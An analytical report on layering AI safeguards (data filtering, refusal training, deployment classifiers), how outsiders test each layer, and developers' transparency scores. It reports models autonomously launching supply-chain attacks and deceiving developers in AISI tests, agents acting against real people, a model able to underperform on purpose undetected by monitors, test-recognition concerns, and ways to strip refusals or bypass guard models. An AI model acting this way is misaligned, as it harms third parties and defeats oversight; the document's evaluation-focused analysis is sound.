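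The Forum's account of the alternatives supports this. The Forum notes that filtering removes useful knowledge, that unlearning is easy to reverse, and that a set of specialised models, each without some dangerous skill, would cost more to build and maintain than one general model. Mistakes in deployment measures are also easier to correct. A developer that sets a classifier's threshold too low can raise it, whereas one that filtered too much text before pretraining might have to train the model again.

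The Forum's claim still appears to hold for the most capable models that Anthropic and Google serve. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 knowing that its weights could help with a known biological weapon, and relied largely on safeguards around the model to make that acceptable. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind say monitoring is necessary because training a model to refuse isn't robust enough on its own. They compare monitoring with refusal training, not with data filtering, so their argument only partly supports the claim.

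Companies also have a commercial reason, which the Forum doesn't mention, to keep advanced biology in the weights and the restrictions outside them. They can train one model and offer it to both approved life scientists and other users. A company that removed the knowledge from its model couldn't sell that capability to the scientists.

Experiments since the Forum's report have made data filtering look more promising, so the balance between it and deployment measures may shift. That balance is already different for open-weight models, because their developers can't count on any deployment filter being in place after release. OpenAI's removal of dangerous biology from the training data for gpt-oss is consistent with this.

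Relying on deployment measures makes theft of the weights more serious, because the thief gets the model's full capability. A rival can also get part of that capability by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety risk because the copied abilities can reappear in a product with weaker safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from using one publicly known distillation technique.

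### Cases between the model and the system

A copy of the weights doesn't include the developer's activation probe, so somebody else who runs the model without the probe loses its protection. Even if the developer publishes the probe, whoever runs the model has to choose to connect it, and further training could change the activations enough to make it unreliable. This fits Kramár and colleagues' classification of their probes as additional systems at deployment time.

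Some developers of open-weight models also publish a guard model, a classifier with its own weights. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples, Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, and Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion. A guard model protects nobody until it is run together with the chat model, and whoever runs the chat model decides whether to do that. A software firm might use Llama Guard and adjust its categories to suit its product. A person who wants help with a weapon would leave the guard model out, or could practise getting past it on a private copy.

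A default system prompt can greatly reduce harmful responses. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests in seven languages, without the extra classifiers and monitoring it uses in production. With no system prompt, 94.67 per cent of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53 per cent in Anthropic's chat app with its default prompt. The share of harmful responses therefore fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34 per cent.

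The prompt also hides a difference between two sets of weights. Without a prompt, the older Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than its successor. In the chat app, the two are almost level, at 99.54 and 99.53 per cent. Someone who saw only the app results would not know that the newer model had become slightly worse at handling harmful requests by itself. A company that builds on the API without a safety prompt gets behaviour closer to the results without a prompt, before any classifiers act. So does anyone who runs the weights elsewhere, unless they obtain the prompt and use it.

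Routing a risky request to a weaker model makes the product's safety depend on a second set of weights. When Fable 5 launched, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests rerouted to it. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to do harm. In Anthropic's benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, flagged biology tasks went to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, so safety there presumably depends more on the second model's own refusals and filters. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a model better at hacking, Fable would become more dangerous even with the same weights and classifiers. If someone ran Fable's weights without Anthropic's software, every request would go to Fable itself, and only its trained refusals could stop it from completing the risky ones.

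## What outsiders can test at each layer

Someone who tests only a finished chat product sees the combined effect of what the model has learned, what it refuses and what the filters block. Products that differ greatly in these three respects can therefore produce the same test results.

### Three products with the same score

Suppose a tester sends a chat product many requests for help with a biological weapon and counts the harmful answers. The rate is three chances multiplied together:

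$$\text{rate of harmful answers} = c \times r \times m$$

Here c is the chance that the model has the knowledge a request calls for, r is the chance that it complies given that it has the knowledge, and m is the chance that the filters miss the answer given that it has the knowledge and complies. Data filtering and unlearning lower c, refusal training lowers r, and classifiers lower m.

The three products below are invented, and each gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of the requests.

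| Product | c | r | m | Rate as sold | Rate with filters off | Rate with filters off and refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% | 50% | 100% |

Product A's model can answer only one request in 25, and its refusals and filters are mediocre. Product B's model can answer everything but almost always declines. Product C's model complies half the time, and good classifiers stop nearly everything it writes.

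A tester with an ordinary account gets 1 per cent from all three. With the filters off, C's rate rises to 50 per cent, while A and B both show 2 per cent. When the refusals are removed too, B's rate rises to 100 per cent, and the tester can finally see that B is as dangerous as C. The tester can then calculate each factor by division. For B, m is 1 per cent divided by 2 per cent, or 0.5, and r is 2 per cent divided by 100 per cent, or 0.02.

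Retrying can partly make up for limited access. If refusals and filters failed at random, a tester who tried every request 100 times would get at least one harmful answer from B or C on about 63 per cent of the requests. The figure for A would never pass 4 per cent, because A's model can't answer the other requests. In practice, though, a model that declines a request once will often decline it again, so the tester has to keep rewording it. Even then, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is still refusing. Retrying also doesn't help the tester tell B from C.

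The formula treats knowledge as something a model either has or lacks, although a half-right answer may still help someone. It also omits account checks and monitoring over weeks, which apply to users rather than to single answers. All three factors are averages over one set of requests. An attacker looks for the phrasing with the highest r and m, so the rate for a determined person can be far above the average.

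The factors also affect each other. A disguise that gets a request past the filters raises m, but it can make the model's answers worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, and that effectively lowers c. Most importantly for product A, c can rise if a search tool or further training supplies what the model lacks, so an attacker with the weights may be able to raise A's figure above the initial 4 per cent.

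### What each kind of access shows

Outsiders get different kinds of access, and each reveals different factors.

| Access | What a tester can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | c × r × m as one number | Which factor is low |
| Same model, filters off | c × r, and m by comparison with the public product | Whether the model can't answer or won't |
| Version without refusal training, filters off | c | How easily further training raises c |
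| Weights | c × r, then c once the tester has trained the refusals away, then how fast c rises | m, because the developer's filters don't come with the weights |
| Training data | No rate, but a likely reason for a low c | The actual values of c, r and m |

When testers measure what a model can do, their conclusion can depend on how they treat its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, did on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical difficulties of making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, well below the expert baseline of 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score was 90.00 per cent.

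The lower figure is c × r, and the higher one is an upper limit on c. They differ by 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra before release, corrects for refusals by leaving out the refused questions, which would give about 86 per cent here. A reader who saw only the uncorrected score would conclude that Astra was below the warning level, even though most of the shortfall came from its safety training.

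SecureBio had better access than most outsiders. It received two versions of Astra with safeguards and one that doesn't refuse biology questions, which developers call a helpful-only model. A tester with all three can compare their responses and doesn't have to guess what the model could have answered when it refused.

A helpful-only model differs from the released model in slightly more than its refusals, though. OpenAI ran both versions on tests of biological design. On a test of predicting changes to a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, respectively. The differences are small and could be noise, but removing refusals alone should not lower a model's score on a harmless prediction task. A tester who measures c on a helpful-only model therefore gets only an estimate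 of c for the released one.

A tester who has the weights can make a helpful-only version without the developer's help. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, did this with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. After fine-tuning, the models refused much less (r in the formula rose), and their accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry (c) stayed about the same.

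A tester with the weights can also fine-tune the model to see whether a low c lasts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, concluded in October 2026 that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A single measurement of c, taken before fine-tuning, would not have revealed this limitation.

Outsiders with access to the training data can use it to help explain a model's test score, although the data doesn't provide a score itself. If a model knows little about dangerous pathogens, its developer may have removed the relevant texts, or the model may be too small to have learned much from them. In the second case, a larger model trained on the same data could be dangerous. Someone who can search the data can tell which case applies and judge how hard it would be for an attacker to find any texts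 that were removed.

How much outsiders can learn depends on time and detail as well as configuration. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. AISI found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from up to 80 per cent of its long simulated cyber runs. Without the reasoning, it is harder to tell whether a model can't do a task, won't do it, or is pretending that it can't. OpenAI reports that Astra can underperform on purpose when told to, without alerting monitors built to detect this.

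### Testing before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in March 2025 that developers should report two kinds of evaluation for every leading model. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a version that refuses nothing, and ideally shows everything the model can do. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the model after refusal training, filtering of inputs and outputs, or both. At the time, most developers reported only one of the two.

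The "pre" in the name can mislead, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same round. A version with all the skills but no refusals may therefore never have existed. In that case, the team says, the developer has to build a helpful-only model for the test.

They argue that each result is easy to misread without the other. If a model has no dangerous knowledge, it may look safe to release, but its developer won't know whether its refusals would hold in a more capable successor. A model that refuses everything may also look safe until somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. The team works through the four possible combinations of results.

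| Dangerous capability before mitigation | Refusals after mitigation | What Bowen and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Probably safe to serve and to release as open weights |
| No | Weak | May be safe to serve now, but strengthen refusals before a more capable model |
| Yes | Strong | Perhaps serve with restrictions, keep the weights secure, and be wary of letting customers fine-tune |
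| Yes | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

They tried the scheme on four models from 2024, all long since replaced, so the results now only illustrate the method. The team had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so it used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that touch on weapons-relevant knowledge but are mild enough that the models almost never refused them. If r and m are both close to 1 for these questions, the score on the public product is close to c.

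To measure compliance, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make. They kept only the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a separate classifier, labeled unsafe. Another automated grader then evaluated the models' responses.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
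| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the paper, sets thresholds of 60 per cent accuracy and 20 per cent compliance, and calls both arbitrary. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could serve o1 but had to guard its weights, and the other two models might have been safe even with open weights. If the acceptable accuracy were 80 per cent, all four would pass on capability, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would be a warning about its successors. Accuracy alone would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same category.

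The case study is better as a demonstration than as a measurement. With 39 requests, 10 to 15 per cent is about four to six answers, so the differences among the three more cautious models are too small to be meaningful. GPT-4o's result, roughly 20 answers, is too far from the rest to be chance, but GPT-4o also wrote the requests and may have phrased them in ways that it was unusually likely to accept. The team treats the accuracy scores as a lower limit, since better prompting might raise them. But multiple-choice questions can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, as O'Brien and colleagues found with the biology questions from the same collection.

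Mild questions are the most useful part for outsiders, because they offer a way to learn about c without the developer's cooperation. They stop working once a developer's filters cover a whole subject, as Anthropic's did for much of research biology in 2026, because the filters then block mild questions along with dangerous ones.

Reporting both tests would be better than reporting only one, but it would not distinguish all three invented products. Product A's result would be 4 per cent before mitigation and 1 per cent after. B and C would both go from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, even though B relies on its refusals and C on its filters. The post-mitigation test combines r and m, so a reader needs a third figure, measured with the filters off and the refusals still in place, to tell whether the refusals or the filters account for most of the reduction.

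The comparison also misses the effect of data filtering. A developer that removes dangerous texts before pretraining has already lowered c by the time anyone can run a pre-mitigation test. Product A's 4 per cent is "pre-mitigation" only in that it excludes the effects of refusals and deployment filters. To measure the data filter's effect, the developer would need a second model trained on unfiltered text.

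Some developers may hesitate to build a helpful-only model because someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend strict limits on who can use the model. They would also let a developer publish only whether the model crossed a set threshold, and give the methods and scores in confidence to a government institute, which would write a public summary. They want such institutes to have the pre-mitigation models too, because an institute that tests only the public product can't check the developer's figure for c.

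### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026, AISI published results from testing GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra's cyber classifiers, which should block such attacks, were off during the tests.

AISI tested what Astra would do without being asked. It gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real systems. Astra sometimes went after outside targets with a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It created fake identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it first made honest contributions to a project to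 win their trust.

Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card put the behaviour at 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention the internet. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The figures may come from different versions of the test or count different things, so the broad finding is more reliable than either number.

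Astra apparently still had its safety training, so the result corresponds to c × r, where r is now the chance that the model attacks on its own initiative. The weights evidently contain the skill, and training did not reliably stop the model from using it in this setting. The 29.2 per cent figure was measured with the filters off, so it gives no information about m and is not the chance that the product will carry out such an attack. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block these attacks, but they may stop nearly all of them or relatively few.

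The comparison with Sol is similarly hard to interpret. A model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds, so Astra, a much better hacker than Sol, would complete more attacks even if it were no more willing to try. But AISI reported that Astra also carried out attack activities more often, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary coding work, by contrast, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, an average over routine coding tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a hacking challenge where earlier attempts have already failed.

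When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs. This change cut the rate about thirtyfold with the same weights, so careful instructions can help operators. It also shows that r depends heavily on the wording of a test, so a single figure for a model's "behaviour with filters off" is incomplete without the prompt.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks.

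Testing without filters can be dangerous, so any outsider who asks for filters-off access has to supply some protection of its own. Before the Astra results, AISI disclosed that it had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models with live internet access, and that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. The agents took 19 such actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", in OpenAI's words. The agents' attempts to get people to run harmful code failed, and Mobile Europe reports that in one case a human reviewer refused to approve the malicious code.

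A later test comes closer to measuring c alone. In December 2026, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. This time AISI told the models to attack. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

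A perfect score is unusually easy to interpret because probabilities that multiply to 1 must each be 1. In the configuration AISI used, the Astra models therefore had the skill and used it when told to. Sol's zero could in principle have more than one cause, but its safeguards were off too, so it presumably failed because it lacked the skill.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were disabled, but doesn't specify whether this included the trained refusals or only the classifiers. If AISI used the released weights, refusal training did not stop the attack, but if it used a helpful-only version, the test did not measure the effect of refusals.

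The skill may also be narrower than a perfect score suggests. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network or responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Still, if c is near 1 for an attack like this, the risk from the public product depends on r and m, and neither test measured m.

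### A review based on unpublished evidence

Some facts about a model's safety would not show up in any test of the product. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did a different kind of check in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

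Anthropic gave METR the full, unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below one of its capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability.

One of these questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had argued, in part, that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That is more reassuring if training never penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since a model that has learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning might look innocent when it isn't. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and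 found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A tester with only the public product, or even the weights, would have found this very hard to discover.

METR also saw material that Anthropic redacted from the public version, including technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models. METR judged the redactions reasonable, because publishing the material could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and it confirmed that the public version marks every redaction. Readers interested in data-level measures therefore have an independent group's judgment that the secrecy is fair, but they still don't know what Anthropic filtered out.

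METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. It thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out that Opus 4 recognised tests and behaved better in them. Among other measures, METR recommended a data-level one, which was to explore whether to filter discussions of scheming strategies out of the pretraining data so that a model would have to work them out for itself.

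The review has clear limits as a check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. It had hoped to interview several employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one. It considered running its own test of Anthropic's monitoring but dropped the idea because its test data wasn't suitable. It can't publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, and Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, although METR says the company changed nothing. Readers are therefore trusting METR's judgement of evidence that came mostly from Anthropic. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, as the correction shows, but the review doesn't provide values for c, r or m.

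### The case for testing only the whole system

Most people who use a chat product have no reason to care which layer a safeguard works at. They use the whole system, so if it gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of dangerous requests, the risk is 1 per cent. On this view, how a developer divides the work between training and filters is an engineering detail.

Layer-by-layer figures can also mislead. Product C gives harmful answers half the time with its filters off, but it is sold with them on, so a headline about the 50 per cent would be unfair to a developer that built good filters. Some faults also appear only when the parts work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The flaws looked harmless until the testers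 combined them with a technique for hijacking the model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the user's session. Separate tests of the model's knowledge, refusals and filters would probably have missed it.

More formally, a developer has to make a convincing case that a model is safe to operate, and one good reason is enough. If the model can't do the dangerous thing, nobody needs to know how well it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide planning, because refusals that are unimportant today will matter when a later model knows more. Their reply is sound, but it is about future models. For a decision about the present one, a very low c would be enough, provided nobody can raise it.

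The whole-system view seems right where every safeguard stays in place. A hospital choosing between two hosted chat products, each with its standard filters, should compare how they behave as sold, because it has no access to the weights and can't switch any safeguards off. It should repeat the comparison after updates, which it can do without knowing c, r or m.

The view is harder to defend when someone removes a layer. A thief who takes the weights does not get the filters, so products A, B and C are no longer equally safe. If the thief runs the model without further training, A and B give harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests, and C to 50 per cent. If the thief can also train the refusals away, B is as unsafe as C. An open-weight release lets anyone do the same legally, and people with suitable texts could raise A's c as well. The 1 per cent rate would be almost irrelevant to a government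 deciding how well a developer must guard its weights.

Trusted customers, such as the vetted users for whom Anthropic lifts its classifiers, are a milder case. C's rate for them is 50 per cent, while B's is still only 2 per cent. Vetted users presumably make far fewer dangerous requests, so the total harm may stay small, but someone who took over one of their accounts would find C much more useful than B.

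An attacker can also remove a model's refusals and leave the filters in place. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got round the checks on customer fine-tuning. A customer who trained the refusals away while the developer's filters stayed on would get harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests from A, 50 per cent from B and 2 per cent from C. Here B is less safe than C, whereas after a simple theft it was safer. A jailbreak that defeated the refusals but not the filters would have the same effect. So neither kind of safeguard is better in general, and a developer that knows which one its product depends on can decide which kind of access to worry about.

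The whole-system view can account for all this if it includes the chance that a layer fails. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a skilled thief gets the weights and removes the refusals. C's expected rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6 per cent. B's is the same, and A's is about 1.2 per cent, provided the thief doesn't also teach the model what it lacks. Even the developer could only guess the real chance of such a theft. But anyone doing this calculation also needs the rate with the safeguards removed, which a test of the product as sold doesn't provide.

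## What developers publish about their mitigations

Few people can test a model with its filters off, so most have to rely on what the developer publishes. The best evidence for comparing developers is the December 2025 edition of Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It is still the latest edition on the index's home page, but the models it covers, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, now have successors.

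### How the team scored the companies

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The team used public documents to write reports for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index. The companies it did not score include Microsoft and Nvidia, which both declined to take part.

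Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could respond before they became final. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points, to about 41 out of 100.

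The scores partly measure how much effort a company put into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mainly because they could use the report to disclose information that wasn't public. A zero can also mean that nobody found the right page. For the six companies whose reports the team wrote, an AI search agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. The team added this information, but an ordinary reader looking for it would probably miss much of it.

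### Results for mitigations

Eight companies list the mitigations they apply in post-training, and five of the eight explain which risk each mitigation addresses. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evidence of how well their mitigations work. No company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Eight companies describe how they protect their weights from theft.

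The table shows the points each company earned. Wan and colleagues give one total for the five Model Mitigations indicators, so the point for theft protection is that total minus the points for post-training.

| Company | Post-training mitigations (of 4) | Theft protection (of 1) | Model Mitigations total (of 5) | Downstream Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
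| IBM | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Amazon | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Writer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All companies | 16 of 52 (31%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 24 of 65 (37%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

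Information about post-training matters most for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. Yet the five companies with open-weight flagships (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) scored about the same on post-training as the other eight. They earned 6 of 20 possible points (30 per cent), while the others earned 10 of 32 (31 per cent). Meta published a fair amount about safeguards that other companies could add around Llama 4, but too little about the safeguards in the model itself to earn any points for them.

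### How the boundary changes the score

Developers earned 37 per cent of the available points for model mitigations. Without the indicator on theft, which is unlike the others in the group, the figure falls to 31 per cent. Moving that indicator to Downstream Mitigations would lower the downstream figure from 75 to 73 per cent.

Moving the theft indicator would also change how some companies compare. Google scores 40 per cent for model mitigations and DeepSeek 20 per cent, but without the indicator both would score 25 per cent. Mistral would drop from 20 per cent to zero, because its only point is for protecting its weights. AI21 Labs and IBM get the theft point even though anyone can download the models in question, because a company can earn it either by describing its protections or by reporting that it has none.

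The gap between 37 and 75 per cent does not directly measure how much more open developers are about their products' safeguards than about their models', because only the model indicators require evidence that mitigations work. Two of the five model indicators require this evidence, or the means to check it, and companies earned only 3 of 26 points on those two. A company can get full marks on the downstream indicators by describing its filters without saying how often they fail.

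A fairer comparison uses only the indicators that give companies points for describing their measures. Companies earned 8 of 13 points, or 62 per cent, for listing post-training mitigations, which is still below 75 per cent but much closer to it. Nobody knows how the downstream group would have scored if the team had asked whether the measures work.

### A developer that relies on data filtering

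A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its model's training data and does no refusal training could earn up to three points under Data Processing, in the upstream part of the index. But those indicators cover every method the developer used to process its data, so it could describe the biology filter thoroughly and still earn nothing if it left out how it removed duplicates.

A developer could earn the point for listing its methods without revealing whether it filters dangerous biology. The scoring notes give a sample answer with six steps, from stripping out web formatting to splitting the text into tokens. One step removes child sexual abuse imagery, but none concerns weapons.

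According to the notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company can earn the effectiveness point under Model Mitigations by publishing risk test results from before and after its post-training mitigations, or by reporting that it "does not mitigate risk in this way". The developer could therefore earn the point by stating that it does no refusal training, but not by publishing an experiment that shows its filter works. The same statement could earn it the point for listing post-training mitigations. It could not truthfully earn the points for mapping mitigations to risks and for reproducible tests this way, because it would have to report no mitigation at all.

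OpenAI's score shows how much the placement of filtering matters. The company earned four of five points for model mitigations on its o3 model and none of the three for data processing. If the index combined all eight indicators in one "mitigations in training" group, OpenAI's share of the points would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, even though it had published the same information.

### A useful disclosure and a vague one

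Both scores come from the same report. OpenAI told Stanford's team that its data pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", without specifying which risks it had in mind, what it removed or how much. It also mentioned "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information and safety classifiers to help keep out harmful material. The scorers found that none of these statements substantively described the processing.

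The information on refusals was much better. OpenAI published results for a helpful-only version of o3 alongside those for the version it planned to launch. When asked about planning a biological attack, the launch version consistently refused to give operational steps. For hacking tests, OpenAI plotted o3's results with and without refusals, so readers can see how much refusals affect the results.

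OpenAI listed three mitigations: training the model to put system instructions first, not to identify people in photographs, and to refuse dangerous biology requests. Stanford CRFM found no test of the first two, but awarded the point because the comparison showed "the effect of combined refusal/monitoring layers". It therefore awarded a point defined by post-training partly on evidence about monitoring, which is a deployment measure.

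OpenAI's report also gives a failure rate for a deployment measure, a monitor for biological risk. In a simulated test, the monitor caught 98.7 per cent of the dangerous examples and missed four, which implies a test set of about 300. OpenAI cited this figure in its answer on capability evaluations. The 2025 index has no indicator for how well a filter works, so the company had no obvious place to put it.

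OpenAI's later safety page for GPT-5.4 Thinking is clearer about which layer it covers. OpenAI explains there that certain results describe only the model and leave out the other layers of protection. It says it expects fewer bad responses in production, but the page doesn't estimate how many fewer.

Stanford's scorers sometimes had to make close calls about whether a disclosure was too vague to earn a point. On how companies acquire data, Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for a plain list of four methods. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a system card passage that mentions public web pages, outside suppliers, paid contractors and consenting users. OpenAI named fairly similar sources but didn't get the point because the scorers found its methods unclear. Anthropic's passage is more specific, particularly about its web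 crawler, but another pair of scorers might have given both companies the same score.

### Why the yearly averages are not a trend

The average for model mitigations was about 26 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 37 per cent in 2025. The team rewrote the questions for 2025, so the rise is not clear evidence of steady progress. Without the new indicator on theft, the 2025 average is 31 per cent, the same as in 2024, though the match is probably a coincidence.

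The set of companies also changed. The team scored 10 companies in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and earned one mitigation point between them. The nine companies also scored in 2024 earned 23 of 45 points, or 51 per cent. Adding the four new companies therefore lowered the 2025 average by 14 percentage points without any company becoming less open.

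The team also gathered information differently each year. In 2023 it searched for public information itself, while in 2024 companies submitted reports and could publish new facts in them. In 2025 it used both methods. All these changes also make the overall averages hard to compare. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the latest result as a decline. Seven of the nine returning companies did score lower than in 2024, while IBM and Writer scored higher. But the team had made several indicators stricter, so a company could have published just as much as before and still lost points.

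Comparing one company's answers to the same question gives better evidence of decline. In 2024, OpenAI said it enforced its rules on users by having classifiers and human reviewers look for misuse, and that repeated violations could lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Wan and colleagues found a much less detailed account for o3 in 2025. As an example, they give a sentence that describes the model refusing to use its image generator but not what happens to a user who keeps trying.

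### What a point does not show

A company that used no mitigations could get full marks for Model Mitigations by saying so, because the rules give credit for honest disclosure. The scores are therefore not a safety ranking. In practice, no company scored above four.

A score of zero for model mitigations doesn't prove that a developer has none. Meta scored zero for Llama 4, but its earlier Llama 3 models had refusal training, which Bowen and colleagues removed in an experiment. xAI also scored zero for Grok 3, and later described refusal training in the model cards for its Grok 4 models.

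Published results also don't always show how much a mitigation helped. IBM's answer on risk evaluation, which Wan and colleagues quote as an example of a direct disclosure, gives scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, where higher is safer, but no scores from before the safety training to compare them with. The quoted figures are also for Granite 3.0, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's model.

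Anthropic, which shares the highest score for model mitigations, has since reported a serious lapse in a deployment measure. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, since outsiders might never have learned of it otherwise. But readers of its earlier descriptions of the filters could not have known that they were off for so many conversations.

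### Whether detail weakens safeguards

Companies often say that publishing more would help attackers or competitors. In their 2025 reports, Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators and Google on 30, while Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27. Google, which gave the most specific reasons, argued that details of its training data could help someone poison that data (plant harmful documents for a model to learn from), and that details of computing power and model design could expose trade secrets or help with reverse engineering.

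Wan and colleagues answer the objection most directly for the security of model weights, where the objection should be strong. They argue that a company can disclose enough to earn the point with "minimal, if any, loss to security". The sample answer in the scoring notes mentions encrypted storage, checks for suspicious queries and monthly audits of staff access. A thief would expect these measures anyway, and the answer doesn't reveal where the weights are or how to get past the protections. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough for the point, although they withhold other information on security grounds.

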